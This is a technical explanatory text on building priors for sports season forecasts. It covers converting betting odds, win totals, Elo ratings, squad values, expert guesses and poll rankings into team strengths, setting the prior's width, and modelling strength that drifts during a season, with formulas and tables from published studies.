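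| Expected points | Title | Top four | Relegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3.0% | 60% | 0.001% |
| 60 | 0.09% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 0.0006% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 40 | 0.000001% | 0.02% | 31% |

The bottom two teams have very different theoretical chances in the title column, about 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 100 million, but no bookmaker quotes odds that long. The longest odds on offer depend more on the bookmaker's caution and the favourite–longshot bias than on the team's strength.

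American football shows the same thing on a smaller scale. TheScore's *NFL win totals* (2026) lists the Tennessee Titans and the Cleveland Browns with the same odds of winning their conference (61) and the same line of 6.5 wins. The odds on more than 6.5 wins were 1.95 for the Titans and 2.30 for the Browns, which suggests that the market expected the Titans to win about half a game more.

### Relegation and top-four odds

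In the table, the relegation column separates teams expected to get 40 and 50 points, and the top-four column separates those expected to get 60 and 70. These markets are most useful where the title odds are least useful. For the 2012–13 Premier League, *Seasonal Linear Predictivity in National Football Championships* (2015) gives average relegation odds of 2.16 for Southampton, 2.50 for Norwich and 4.95 for Queens Park Rangers. The inverses, before removing the margin, are 46%, 40% and 20%. With luck of 8 points, the gap between Southampton and Queens Park Rangers corresponds to about 6 points over a season. (Queens Park Rangers went down and the other two stayed up, which will happen often enough with chances like these.)

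Top-four and relegation markets are easy to add to the loop, because every simulated season already produces a full table. The forecaster counts top-four finishes and relegations as well as titles, and adjusts the strengths to reduce the total error over all three markets. *A market-initialised accelerated failure time model for in-play football forecasting* (2026) similarly fits the two teams' scoring rates in a single match to the odds on the result and on the total number of goals at five thresholds.

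With several markets there are more prices than strengths, so no set of strengths will fit them all and the forecaster has to decide which prices to trust. Measuring fit by the gap in log-odds gives every team equal weight, including the outsiders, whose odds are the least reliable. It is better to give little or no weight to any probability below about 1% or above 99%. Most teams will still have a useful price in at least one market.

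### Converting a win total

A line on wins or points is the easiest market to use, because it applies to every team and needs almost no simulation. A line of 10.5 wins in a 17-game NFL season is a win rate of 10.5/17, or 61.8%. Against an average opponent, Bradley–Terry gives

$$\theta=\ln\frac{0.618}{1-0.618}=0.48$$

so the team is 0.48 stronger than average on the log scale. The true figure is slightly higher, since opponents vary in strength and this variation pulls a good team's win rate a little towards 50%.

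For football the conversion has to allow for draws. A line of 66.5 points in 38 matches is 1.75 points per match. In the ordered logit model with thresholds at −0.55 and 0.55, and ignoring home advantage, a team averages 1.75 points when it is 0.55 stronger than its opponent, because it wins 50% of the time, draws 25% and loses 25%.

In the NFL, teams play very different schedules, so all the strengths have to be estimated together. Pelechrinis (2017), in *iWinRNFL*, gives each team a rating ρ<sub>i</sub> in points above average and treats the winning margin as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 14 points. A team favoured by *p* points then wins with probability Φ(*p*/14), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding these probabilities over a team's real fixtures gives its expected wins E[*W<sub>i</sub>*]. The ratings, together with a value for home advantage, are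 those that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{32}\left(\lambda_i-E[W_i]\right)^2$$

where λ<sub>i</sub> is team *i*'s line and the ratings sum to zero. On this scale, 10.5 wins against average opponents is a rating of about 4.2 points.

The schedule can make a large difference to the strength implied by a team's expected wins. In nfelo's *Team Rankings and Stats*, which covers win totals since 2003, the Atlanta Falcons and the Houston Texans both had 9.6 expected wins before the 2024 season. The Falcons' opponents were 1.4 points worse than average and the Texans' opponents were 1.2 points better, so nfelo rated the Falcons 0.6 points above average and the Texans 3.1. That gap was enough to make the Texans 57% favourites on neutral ground.

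The line alone is a coarse measure of team strength. Before the 2026 season, seven teams had a line of 10.5 at the bookmaker FanDuel, according to TSN's *Win totals for all 32 NFL teams* (2026), and only the odds on each side distinguished them. nfelo adjusts for these odds, but its adjustment looks too small. In 2024 the Baltimore Ravens had a line of 11.5 and, with the bookmaker's margin removed, a 34% chance of going over it. nfelo lowered the total to 11.2. NFL lines miss by an average of 2.2 wins, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.75, so a 34% chance of going over 11.5 implies an expected total of about 10.4.

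### When the market is unsure of the strengths

The loop described so far gives each team one fixed strength, so all the randomness in the simulated season comes from luck. This is a problem because the title odds also reflect bookmakers' and bettors' uncertainty about the strengths.

The effect is easiest to see with two teams competing for a title. Let *d* be the number of points by which the better team should finish ahead, and let *s* be the standard deviation of luck in the difference between their totals. If everyone knew *d*, the better team's title chance would be Φ(*d*/*s*). If the market's uncertainty about *d* has standard deviation *t*, the two variances add up, and the market's probability is

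$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}\right)$$

A forecaster who inverts this probability with fixed strengths looks for the gap d̂ that solves Φ(d̂/*s*) = *P*, and finds

$$\hat d=d\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

The recovered gap is always too small. When *s* and *t* are equal, it is 71% of the true gap.

It is realistic to give luck and uncertainty about team strength equal standard deviations. Luck alone gives an average NFL team a standard deviation of 2 wins in a 16-game season. The errors of the betting lines on season wins have a standard deviation of about 2.75, so uncertainty about strength must contribute roughly 1.9.

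The forecaster then adds a variance to the recovered strengths, as a prior normally requires, and simulates the season. This makes the error worse because it counts the same uncertainty twice. Suppose *d* is 12 points and *s* and *t* are both 10. The market gives the better team an 80% chance, and the inversion with fixed strengths returns a gap of 8.5 points. With the uncertainty of 10 points added back, the simulation gives the better team only a 73% chance, which no longer matches the original odds.

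The error is largest for outsiders. Suppose the market's uncertainty about the strength of the mid-table team with 50 expected points in the league table above has a standard deviation of 8 points, the same as luck. The team's title chance then rises from about 1 in 160,000 to about 1 in 1,000. A forecaster whose model treats strength as fixed can match that chance only by giving the team about 60 expected points, which is 10 too many.

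This error is easy to overlook because pre-season ratings should be fairly close together anyway. Paine (2024), in *2024 NFL Elo Ratings and Projections*, expects the spread of ratings to grow during the season, since less is known about the teams at the start. But the best guesses behind the odds are already closer together for that reason, and the inversion shrinks the gaps again.

Uncertainty about team strength has little effect on ratings recovered from win totals. Expected wins are the sum of a team's win probabilities in individual games, so the size of this uncertainty matters relative to the luck in one game rather than the luck in a whole season. An uncertainty of 1.9 wins equals about 4 points per game, and the luck in one NFL game has a standard deviation of 14 points. The recovered rating is then 14/√(14² + 4²), or 96%, of the true one.

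### Fitting with uncertain strengths

The forecaster can fix this by including the uncertainty while fitting. The forecaster first chooses a standard deviation τ for the strengths. The program then draws new strengths before each simulated season, as an ordinary season simulation does, using normal distributions with standard deviation τ centred on the current guesses. It keeps those strengths for the whole season because new draws for every match would mostly average out, as luck does. After each round of simulations, the program corrects the centres but leaves τ unchanged. When the loop stops, the centres and τ form the prior, and a season simulation that uses them reproduces the market's title probabilities.

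Whelan and Wodon (2020) describe the same kind of averaging over many sets of strengths in *Prediction and Evaluation in College Hockey using the Bradley-Terry-Zermelo Model*. In *four million world cups*, ssp3nc3r forecast the 2026 World Cup by simulating 1,000 tournaments with each of 4,000 sets. For fitting, simulating one season per set is usually more efficient, because it covers more sets for the same amount of computing.

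Some forecasters instead include the uncertainty by updating team ratings as they simulate a season. In the NFL model described in Silver Bulletin's *How our ELWAY forecasts work*, each simulated result changes the team's rating for the rest of that season. A team that wins its first few simulated games becomes stronger in the later ones, much as if it had drawn a high strength at the start. If the updates are the right size, this gives about the same spread of final tables as drawing strengths at the start. Using both methods at full size would again count the uncertainty twice.

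Title odds alone can't determine τ, because a large gap with much uncertainty and a small gap with little uncertainty give the same probability, but a second market can help. If a team has a points line of 50 and a title chance of 1 in 1,000, and the champion needs 85, the total standard deviation must be about 11.3 points. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of 8 points for the team's strength. The favourite–longshot bias will inflate this figure, but not by much, since a real chance of 1 in 2,000 would still give 7 points. Odds on the opening matches offer another check, because uncertainty about strength has little effect on a single match, though they won't always agree with the season markets. CBS Sports' *2025 NFL power ratings* (2025) used both opening-week point spreads and win totals, and could not remove some contradictions between them. Injuries could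 cause some of these, as a player who misses the first week may be back for most of the season.

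## Turning Elo ratings and other rankings into a prior

Elo ratings need less conversion than title odds because they already measure each team's strength on a single scale. The forecaster has to change the units and then decide how much to trust ratings based on last season's matches.

### The Elo formulas

Arpad Elo developed the system for chess. If team *i* has rating *R<sub>i</sub>* and plays at home against team *j*, its expected score is

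$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i+H-R_j)/400}}$$

where *H* is home advantage in rating points, or zero on neutral ground. The actual score *S* is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a defeat. After the match the rating becomes

$$R_i'=R_i+K(S-E)$$

and the opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. The constant *K* sets how fast ratings react to results.

Football versions of Elo usually vary *K*. *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction* (Rezaei and Samadi, 2026) uses 60 for World Cup matches, 35 for continental championships, 25 for qualifiers and 20 for friendlies. It multiplies the rating change by 1.5 for a two-goal win and by 1.75 for a three-goal win, and raises the multiplier by 0.125 for each further goal.

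In one of their examples, Spain, rated 2123, plays Morocco, rated 1923, on neutral ground. The 200-point difference gives Spain an expected score of 0.76. If the teams drew at a World Cup, Spain's rating would change by 60 × (0.5 − 0.76) = −15.6 points, to 2107.4, and Morocco's would rise to 1938.6. A 3–0 win for Spain would move 60 × 1.75 × 0.24 = 25.2 points from Morocco to Spain.

### From rating points to log-strength

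Since 10 equals e<sup>ln 10</sup>, Elo's expected score is the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$\theta_i=\frac{\ln 10}{400}\,R_i\approx 0.00576\,R_i$$

One unit of log-strength is therefore about 174 rating points, and Spain's lead over Morocco is 1.15 units. If strengths are written as ratios, a team twice as strong as another is rated about 120 points higher (400 × log<sub>10</sub> 2). For a league, the forecaster first subtracts the average rating, so a team rated 1700 in a league that averages 1600 gets a prior mean of 0.58.

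Spain's expected score of 0.76 counts a draw as half a win, so it is higher than Spain's chance of winning. Rezaei and Samadi also fitted separate probabilities for wins, draws and defeats to 20,775 international matches. Their coefficients give Spain a 61% chance of winning, a draw 23% and Morocco 16%.

Ratings also contain noise, because luck affects every result and every result moves the rating. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) shows that this noise makes differences between settled ratings exaggerate differences in true strength. In a simulated competition among 30 players, predictions were best when rating differences were divided by 1.13 for *K* = 20 and by 1.45 for *K* = 60. With *K* = 60, a 200-point lead would shrink to 138 points, lowering the expected score from 0.76 to 0.69. The noise also sets a minimum width for the prior.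 At *K* = 20, Szczecinski's formula gives a rating a standard deviation of about 42 points, or 0.24 in log-strength.

### Letting the data decide how much a rating counts

The simplest method is to plug the converted rating in as the prior mean. This works only if the rating's scale suits the competition, and many rankings have no known conversion factor. The alternative is to treat the rating as a predictor of strength:

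$$\theta_i\sim N(\beta x_i,\ \sigma^2)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the team's rating after subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. β is how much strength the model adds for each standard deviation of rating, and σ is the spread in strength that the rating doesn't explain. The model estimates both from match results. If the rating is useless, β comes out near zero and all teams start roughly equal.

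*A simple Bayesian procedure for forecasting* (Foulley, 2015) applied this method to the 2013–14 Champions League with two ratings. UEFA's club coefficient, which determines the seeding, covers five seasons of European matches. The Football Club World Ranking covers the previous 52 weeks of domestic and international matches. The previous season's results gave a β of about 0.25 for the UEFA coefficient and 0.43 for the world ranking. The unexplained spread σ was about 0.37 without a rating, 0.32 with the UEFA coefficient and 0.14 with the world ranking.

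Barcelona's world ranking score was 1.65 standard deviations above Manchester City's, so its prior strength was 0.43 × 1.65 = 0.71 higher. With Foulley's values for home advantage and draws, a match at City's ground gave City about a 21% chance of winning and Barcelona 56%. By the time the teams met in the round of 16, the group results had changed these figures to 25% and 51%. The version without a rating made City the favourite at 53%, but Barcelona won 2–0.

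The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the actual result, along with its overall Brier score.

| Rating used | Group stage | Round of 16 | Quarter-finals onwards | All matches | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 41.3% | 38.7% | 38.3% | 0.685 |
| UEFA coefficient | 43.4% | 45.9% | 39.0% | 43.3% | 0.595 |
| World ranking | 47.9% | 51.2% | 38.7% | 47.4% | 0.530 |

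The world ranking raised the average probability by 24% and cut the Brier score by 23%. Foulley averages the Brier score over the posterior, which makes it higher than the usual calculation, so it can't be compared with scores from other studies. The gain had disappeared by the quarter-finals. Foulley attributes this to results having outweighed the prior by then, which makes sense, but only 13 matches remained. The test covers a single season. It is good evidence that a rating helps when teams have played few matches against each other, but weak evidence about which rating is best.

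### Repairs before the season starts

A team's final rating from last season is usually too extreme for the new one. Part of a champion's high rating is luck, and players and coaches leave over the summer. The usual repair pulls every rating towards the mean *m*:

$$R_{\text{start}}=m+c\,(R_{\text{end}}-m)$$

With *m* = 1500 and *c* = 0.75, a team that finished at 1700 starts the new season at 1650. The right *c* depends on how much team strengths change between seasons, which the next section covers.

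Retro Stat Sports' *USA Methodology* uses the correlation between the old and new seasons' standings to set how far it pulls ratings toward the average. This works for historical ratings, but a forecaster doesn't have the new season's standings yet and would have to use the correlation from earlier pairs of seasons. The college football site Hansen Ratings doesn't pull its ratings toward the average, because every attempt made its predictions worse. However, its pre-season ratings are weighted averages of five seasons, which already reduces the effect of one unusually good or bad year.

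The regression method needs no separate pull toward the mean, because β comes out smaller if last season's ratings carry over badly. Standardizing the ratings also cancels any pull that is the same for every team.

**Promoted teams** need a different correction. Elo only moves points between teams that play each other, so a rating earned in the second division is a poor guide to strength in the first unless enough matches link the two. If each division has its own ratings, a second-division champion rated 1700 would start level with one of the best teams in the first division.

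American leagues have no promotion, but new franchises pose the same problem. In *NFL Elo ratings are back*, Paine starts new franchises at 1300 and pulls the other teams' ratings towards 1505 rather than 1500 to balance the newcomers' low ratings. A team rated 1300 has an expected score of 0.235 against one rated 1505, or about four wins in a 17-game season. Retro Stat Sports starts new teams at 1275 in the NFL, 1425 in baseball and 1450 in Major League Soccer.

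A football forecaster can estimate a similar starting value from past promoted clubs. If those clubs averaged 38 points from 38 matches, the conversion used for a points line gives a strength of −0.55, or about 96 Elo points below the league average. The forecaster can then adjust each club for its second-division record, though by less than that record suggests.

Errors in the starting rating last a long time. By Szczecinski's approximation, a fraction e<sup>−*n*/τ</sup> of the initial error remains after *n* matches, where τ is 4 × 174/*K*. With *K* = 20, τ is about 35 matches, so about a third of the error remains after a 38-match season. National teams play far fewer matches, and when Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's Elo-based men's ranking, the ratings of the vast majority of teams had not settled. If teams' starting ratings were closer together than their true strengths, unsettled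 ratings can also be too close together, and the forecaster should then stretch the differences instead of shrinking them.

Elo ratings don't reflect **transfers** until the new team has played. A club that sells its best striker in August keeps the rating that the striker helped it earn. Some rating systems therefore add information about the players. Silver Bulletin's NFL ratings include a separate quarterback rating, and Hansen Ratings adjusts for returning players and coaching changes. Silver Bulletin's *How we calculate our PELE ratings* (2026) describes an international football system that combines match results with players' market values. Club forecasters can similarly add squad values to their ratings.

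### Squad market values

The website Transfermarkt estimates players' market values, drawing on the judgement of its users. Adding up the values of a club's players gives a measure of strength that doesn't depend directly on the club's results. In *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions* (September 2026), Csurilla and Csató compared these values with Elo ratings using 1,503 Champions League and Europa League matches from 2020–21 to 2024–25.

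Throughout each season, Csurilla and Csató used each club's Elo rating from 1 September and its squad value from the previous season. Squad values were available for both clubs in 1,394 matches, and the clubs without them were mostly weaker. To forecast each season, they fitted an ordered probit to all earlier seasons. They used the 2022–23 forecasts to learn how to weight the two measures, which left 600 matches from the next two seasons for the main evaluation.

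| Forecast | RPS × 100 | Log loss | Most likely result occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past frequencies of results | 23.07 | 1.029 | 51.0% |
| Elo | 19.73 | 0.932 | 55.8% |
| Squad value | 19.53 | 0.928 | 57.7% |
| One model with both | 19.54 | 0.926 | 56.0% |
| Equal-weight average | 19.43 | 0.923 | 56.8% |
| Average with estimated weights | 19.48 | 0.925 | 56.3% |

Two of the differences in RPS among the five strength-based forecasts were statistically significant. The equal-weight average beat Elo by 0.30 (p = 0.045), and the model with both measures beat Elo by 0.19 (p = 0.012). Squad values alone were not significantly better than Elo (p = 0.51), and the equal-weight average was not significantly better than squad values alone (p = 0.50). Estimating the weights gave squad values 35% to 40% of the weight and did not improve on equal weighting.

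Even the significant results are fairly weak. Csurilla and Csató made eight comparisons without correcting for their number, and the equal-weight average's advantage over Elo was not significant in log loss (p = 0.08). Elo was also more accurate than squad values in 2023–24 but less accurate in 2024–25. But the average still had the best RPS in all seven restricted samples, such as those without extra time, finals or second legs.

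The two measures contain much of the same information. Across matches, the difference in Elo and the difference in the logarithm of squad value had a correlation of 0.877. The test probably understates what squad values can add, because it used values from the previous season, which miss the latest summer's transfers. A forecaster can use current values, provided they date from before the first match.

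Peeters (2018) found that market values clearly beat Elo for national teams. Csurilla and Csató suggest that Elo does better for clubs because clubs play many more matches, although their study can't test this.

Their results can also be used to check the plug-in conversion. In the Elo-only model, a difference of one standard deviation, or 169 points, moved the match balance by 0.596 on the normal scale, which is about 0.95 on the logistic scale (the conversion factor is about 1.6). The standard conversion gives 169 × ln(10)/400 = 0.97, so it is about right for these ratings. Home advantage did not transfer as well. Their best estimate for the 2024–25 forecasts was 73 points, well below the 100 that Rezaei and Samadi use for national teams, so it is safer to estimate home advantage for each competition.

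### Expert guesses as imaginary matches

Experts can also supply the prior directly. In *A Bayesian approach for predicting match outcomes*, Suzuki and colleagues (2010) combined experts' opinions with FIFA ratings to forecast the 2006 World Cup. In *Predicting match outcomes in the 2006 football world cup considering time-effect weights*, Salasar, Suzuki and colleagues (2012) set out the full model and varied the weight given to the experts' opinions.

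In the model, team A's goals against team B follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ<sub>A</sub>*R*<sub>A</sub>/*R*<sub>B</sub>, where *R* is the FIFA rating. Before each round, ten experts independently guessed the score of every match. Experts find guessing scores easier than choosing a value for λ. The model treats each guess as a match result with weight *a*, between 0 and 1. At *a* = 0.1 the ten guesses count as one match, and at *a* = 1 they count as ten.

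If the guesses give team A a total of *G* goals, the prior for λ<sub>A</sub> is a gamma distribution, a standard choice for a positive quantity:

$$\lambda_A\sim\text{Gamma}\!\left(aG+\tfrac12,\ 10a\,\frac{R_A}{R_B}\right)$$

Its mean is the first number divided by the second. Multiplying by *R*<sub>A</sub>/*R*<sub>B</sub> gives A's expected goals, (*aG* + ½)/(10*a*). The FIFA ratings cancel out, so before any matches the forecast depends only on the experts' guesses. If those guesses average 1.8 goals, the forecast is 1.85 at full weight (*a* = 1) but 2.3 at *a* = 0.1. The ½ comes from the model's initial uninformative prior, and it matters more when the guesses have less weight.

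The FIFA ratings matter once there are results, because they adjust for the strength of past opponents. If team A scores four goals against a team with half its rating, that suggests a λ<sub>A</sub> of 2, and therefore two goals against an equally rated team. But this adjustment depends on the ratio of the ratings, so adding 500 points to every team's rating would change the forecasts. Elo forecasts would stay the same because they depend only on rating differences.

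Teams also gained points in the FIFA ratings of the time by playing more matches, according to Suzuki and Ohmori in *Effectiveness of FIFA/Coca-Cola World Ranking in Predicting the Results of FIFA World Cup Finals*. This put tournament hosts at a disadvantage because they did not have to qualify. FIFA changed the system after the 2006 World Cup.

The next table gives the title chances that Salasar and colleagues simulated just before the round of 16, with equal weight on all three group matches.

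| Team | Experts ignored | Experts at full weight |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 18.5% | 25.6% |
| Brazil | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Germany | 15.8% | 16.8% |
| Portugal | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Italy | 5.5% | 6.9% |
| France | 0.7% | 4.0% |

Italy beat France in the final. Salasar and colleagues conclude that the experts improved the predictions, and the experts did raise both finalists' chances. But the experts also added 12 percentage points to the chances of Argentina and Brazil, who both lost in the quarter-finals, and only 4 points in total to those of the four semi-finalists. One tournament is too little evidence to tell whether the experts helped.

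The model also counted earlier matches twice, once directly and once through the experts, who had seen those matches when they guessed again before each round. A forecaster who wants a pre-season prior should collect all the guesses before the first match and leave them unchanged.

Foulley uses the second leg of Bayern Munich's 2014 semi-final against Real Madrid to show how much the choice of weight matters. The model gave Bayern a 58% chance of winning the match, and an imaginary expert gave it 15%. The combined estimate was 45% when the expert's weight was 10, 33% when it was 20 and 22% when it was 50. The weight should therefore be based on the panel's past accuracy, and should be small if the panel has no record.

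### How poll voters update

The Associated Press poll of American college football is a much larger record of expert judgement. About 65 journalists each rank the top 25 teams before the season and again every week. *Testing Bayesian Updating with the AP Top 25* (Stone, 2008) uses the ballots of 64 voters from the first seven weeks of the 2006 season to test how well they revised their rankings.

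Stone treated each voter's final ranking as the truth. He built the prior by counting how often teams at each current rank ended the season at each final rank, and he built the likelihood from the scores of past games between teams of different final ranks. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate the ranking that each voter should have had after every game.

| Event | Actual change in rank | Change by Bayes' rule |
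|---|---|---|
| Top-10 team loses | down 6.7 places | down 3.4 |
| Team ranked 11–25 loses | down 4.0 | down 4.7 |
| Team ranked 21–25 wins | up 2.4 | up 4.6 |

Voters overreacted to defeats of the best teams, even though their opinions of those teams were the most reliable part of their ballots. They also gave too much credit for home wins and too little for large victories over weak opponents. Stone attributes these errors to voters responding to whatever is most noticeable. A top team's defeat is easier to notice than the strength of the evidence behind its ranking.

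The rankings were still informative. In Stone's sample, voters' ranks before each game missed the final ranks by an average of 3.73 places, against 5.05 if every team had the same rank. The voters' updates reduced the error to 3.61, and Bayes' rule reduced it to 3.39. But Bayes' rule had no advantage in the combined poll for 2004 to 2006, which missed by 6.30 places, against 6.33 for the Bayesian version. These errors are larger because the combined lists include more teams. Averaging apparently cancels many individual mistakes and pools information that Stone's calculation lacked. Stone and Zafar, in *Do we follow others when we should outside the lab*, found that voters learn something from the other voters' rankings but still give them too little weight.

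A forecaster should therefore use the combined pre-season poll rather than one expert's list, and update it with the match model. Switching to the latest poll each week would bring in the voters' overreactions and count the same results twice.

### Giving an ordering a scale

A ranking gives the order of the teams but not the gaps between them, which can vary a lot. In MacFax's *World Cup · Elo Rankings* (2026), the third- and fourth-ranked teams were 40 Elo points apart on 9 June 2026, and the sixth and seventh were 7 apart.

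If the same ranking exists for many past seasons, the forecaster can average the points or wins of teams at each rank and convert that average to log-strength in the same way as a betting line on season points. The forecaster should also average neighbouring ranks together, because a single season is very noisy. In the 2006 preseason ballots, teams that voters ranked first finished eighth on average and those ranked eighth finished tenth, but those ranked tenth finished nineteenth.

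The pattern is clearer in Stone's longer record, where teams in the top 10 of the combined preseason poll had an expected final rank of 12.5, compared with 27.7 for teams ranked 11–25 and 32.7 for those ranked 26–35. The top 10 are far ahead of the other two groups, which are close together. A prior with equal steps between ranks would therefore be too confident about the order of the middle teams.

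Without such a history, the forecaster can assume that team strengths follow a normal distribution. The team ranked *k* out of *n* then gets approximately the score

$$x_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k-0.375}{n+0.25}\right)$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a share of the normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. In a league of 20 teams the first four scores are 1.87, 1.40, 1.13 and 0.92, while the tenth and eleventh teams get 0.06 and −0.06. Suppose log-strengths in the league usually have a standard deviation of 0.6. The top two teams are then 0.28, or about 49 Elo points, apart, and the two middle teams only 13 points apart.

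These distances would be correct only if the ranking were perfectly accurate, so they are too large. The normal scores should go into the regression prior as *x<sub>i</sub>*, with β estimated from past results. If the ranking had a correlation of 0.8 with true strength, β would be 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and the gap between the top two teams would shrink to 39 points.

Distances derived from the votes themselves measure how much the voters agree, not how much better one team is than another. For example, a Bradley–Terry model can treat each ballot that puts one team above another as a win. If all 65 voters think one team is slightly better than every other team, the model gives it an infinite strength, just as it does for a team that has won all its matches.

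## How firmly to hold the prior and how fast to let it go

Odds and ratings supply the centre of a prior, which is the forecaster's best guess. It is harder to choose the prior's width, which determines how much evidence it takes to move that guess. Converting the width into a number of matches makes it easier to judge.

### Width as a number of matches

Suppose a forecaster believes that team A is twice as strong as team B, so that A wins two-thirds of their matches. Statisticians measure evidence by its information, which is the inverse of the variance. In the Bradley–Terry model, one match carries information *p*(1 − *p*) about the gap between the two log-strengths, where *p* is A's chance of winning. Here that is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. If the prior on the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5, its information is 1/0.5² = 4. Dividing 4 by 2/9 gives 18, so the prior is worth 18 matches between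 the two teams. After *n* real matches,

$$\text{weight on the results}\approx\frac{n}{n+18}$$

A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 is worth 18 matches, so the results get a quarter of the weight after six matches and half after 18. A prior with a standard deviation of 1 is worth only 4.5 matches, so the results get 57% of the weight after six.

The narrower prior is equivalent to 18 earlier matches of which A won 12. If B then wins the first three real matches, A's estimated chance of winning the next one falls from 67% to 12/21, or 57%. The wider prior is equivalent to three wins in 4.5 matches, and the same three defeats lower the estimate to 40%.

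Lopsided matches carry less information than even ones. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 carries as much information as 16 matches between equal teams, or 44 matches where one team wins 90% of the time.

Two teams in a league rarely meet 18 times, but every match against an opponent of known strength also helps to estimate a team's strength. A prior with standard deviation σ on one team's strength carries about as much information as 4/σ² matches against average opponents. The forecaster should check whether a quoted standard deviation refers to one team or to the gap between two, because the gap has twice the variance if both teams have independent priors with the same standard deviation. A standard deviation of 0.5 on the gap therefore means 0.35 on each team, which is equivalent to 32 matches against average opponents.

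### Fictitious games and baseball's 70

For one family of priors the conversion into matches is exact. Whelan considers the prior density

$$f(\theta)\propto\frac{1}{(1+e^{-\theta})^{\eta}\,(1+e^{\theta})^{\eta}}$$

and shows that it has the same effect as adding η wins and η defeats against a fictitious team of log-strength zero. With η = 1, every chance of beating that team is equally likely beforehand. With η = 8, the standard deviation is 0.52, close to the 0.5 that the 4/σ² rule gives for 16 games. The rule is less accurate for very wide priors.

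A forecaster can also make the fictitious wins and defeats unequal. For example, 12 wins and 6 defeats describe a team believed to be twice as strong as average.

For a normal prior, Whelan and Wodon give the equation that the most probable strengths satisfy. With a prior centred on *m* instead of zero, it becomes

$$\theta=m+\sigma^2\,(\text{actual wins}-\text{expected wins})$$

where the expected wins are calculated from the new estimate θ. If σ is 0.5, each win above expectation raises the estimate by 0.25.

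Baseball analysts do similar arithmetic and call it regression to the mean. The Hardball Times' *Elo vs. Regression to the Mean* adds about 70 average games, or 35 wins and 35 defeats, to a major league team's record. A team that starts 15–10 has won 60% of its games, but its estimated true win rate is (15 + 35)/(25 + 70), or 52.6%. At 60–40 the estimate is 55.9%. Adding 70 games implies that true win rates have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, or about 10 wins over a 162-game season. The 70 games are also close to the 80 fictitious games that Glickman found best for the 2025 season.

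Seventy games is the right number for a forecaster who knows nothing about the team. A pre-season forecast that explains half of the variance in team strength halves the uncertainty, so it is worth 140 games. These games should be split into wins and losses at the forecast win rate. If that rate is 55%, they include 77 wins, and the estimated win rate after the 15–10 start is (15 + 77)/(25 + 140), or 55.8%.

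### Estimating the width from past seasons

To estimate the width, the forecaster compares the pre-season strengths *m* from earlier years with strengths θ̂ estimated from those seasons' results alone. The differences come partly from errors in the prior and partly from luck in the results. Since the two variances add up, the forecaster subtracts the second:

$$\tau^2=\text{mean}\,(\hat\theta-m)^2-\text{mean}\,(s^2)$$

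Here *s* is the standard error of each θ̂, and τ is the width of the prior. In the ordered logit model with thresholds at −0.55 and 0.55, a match between equal teams provides information of about 0.29, so *s* is about 0.30 after 38 matches. If the typical (root-mean-square) difference between θ̂ and *m* is 0.45, then τ² is 0.2025 − 0.09, which makes τ about 0.34 and the prior worth about 30 matches. A forecaster who forgot to subtract *s*², the variance due to luck, would set τ to 0.45 and treat the prior as worth only 17 matches.

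One season of a 20-team league is not enough to estimate τ precisely. In the example, one season would give a range of about 0.22 to 0.42, while ten seasons would narrow it to 0.30 to 0.36.

The same subtraction works in wins or points. For NFL win totals, the standard deviation is about 2.75 wins in total and 2 from luck. The number of matches is the length of the season times the variance of luck, divided by the variance that remains:

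$$16\times\frac{2^2}{2.75^2-2^2}\approx 18$$

A pre-season win total should get slightly more weight than a full season of wins and losses. Scores contain more information than wins, so the same prior is worth fewer games to a model that uses scores. If the prior has an uncertainty of 4 points per game and luck accounts for 14 points in a single game, the prior is worth (14/4)², or about 12 games.

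The end-of-season estimates must not include the prior. Many published ratings still give the pre-season rating some weight in the final week, so comparing them with the pre-season rating would make the prior look better than it is.

A prior based on last season alone should be fairly wide. TeamRankings' *NFL Preseason Rankings Methodology* reports that the site's final team ratings have a correlation of 0.48 with those of the season before, 0.38 with those of two seasons before and 0.23 with those of three seasons before. A correlation of 0.48 leaves 88% of the standard deviation unexplained. Some of that is noise in the ratings, but last season's rating should clearly be combined with other information.

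### Strength that drifts

So far each team has kept one strength all season. In practice, players get injured and clubs change coaches, so a result from August says less about a team in April than a result from March. A drift model allows for this by changing the prior before each round of matches:

$$\theta_{\text{next week}}=\gamma\,\theta_{\text{this week}}+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N(0,\sigma_{\text{week}}^2)$$

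The factor γ pulls each team slightly towards the average, and the random step ε widens the distribution. The model then updates with the new results. A second pair of numbers, γ<sub>season</sub> and σ<sub>season</sub>, accounts for the larger change over the summer.

Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017), in *How Often Does the Best Team Win?*, estimated these numbers for four American leagues from the betting odds on nearly every regular-season game from 2006 to 2016 (to 2015 in the NFL). Their model explains the log-odds of the market's win probability by the difference in team strengths, home advantage and noise. The last two columns of the table, derived from their estimates, show how many games a prior based on last season's final strength is worth in the first week of the new season, and how many it would be worth in the last week if the forecaster had seen no results.

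| League | γ<sub>season</sub> | σ<sub>season</sub> | γ<sub>week</sub> | σ<sub>week</sub> | Games, first week | Games, last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFL | 0.69 | 0.331 | 0.978 | 0.147 | 37 | 13 |
| NBA | 0.62 | 0.440 | 0.977 | 0.166 | 21 | 8 |
| Baseball (MLB) | 0.62 | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.027 | 460 | 130 |
| Ice hockey (NHL) | 0.54 | 0.121 | 0.993 | 0.053 | 270 | 54 |

The γ<sub>season</sub> column gives natural starting values for the factor that pulls last season's ratings towards the mean. The uncertainty ranges for this factor overlap for every pair of leagues except the NFL and the NHL. Ratings based on results contain more luck than market odds do, so they may need a stronger pull.

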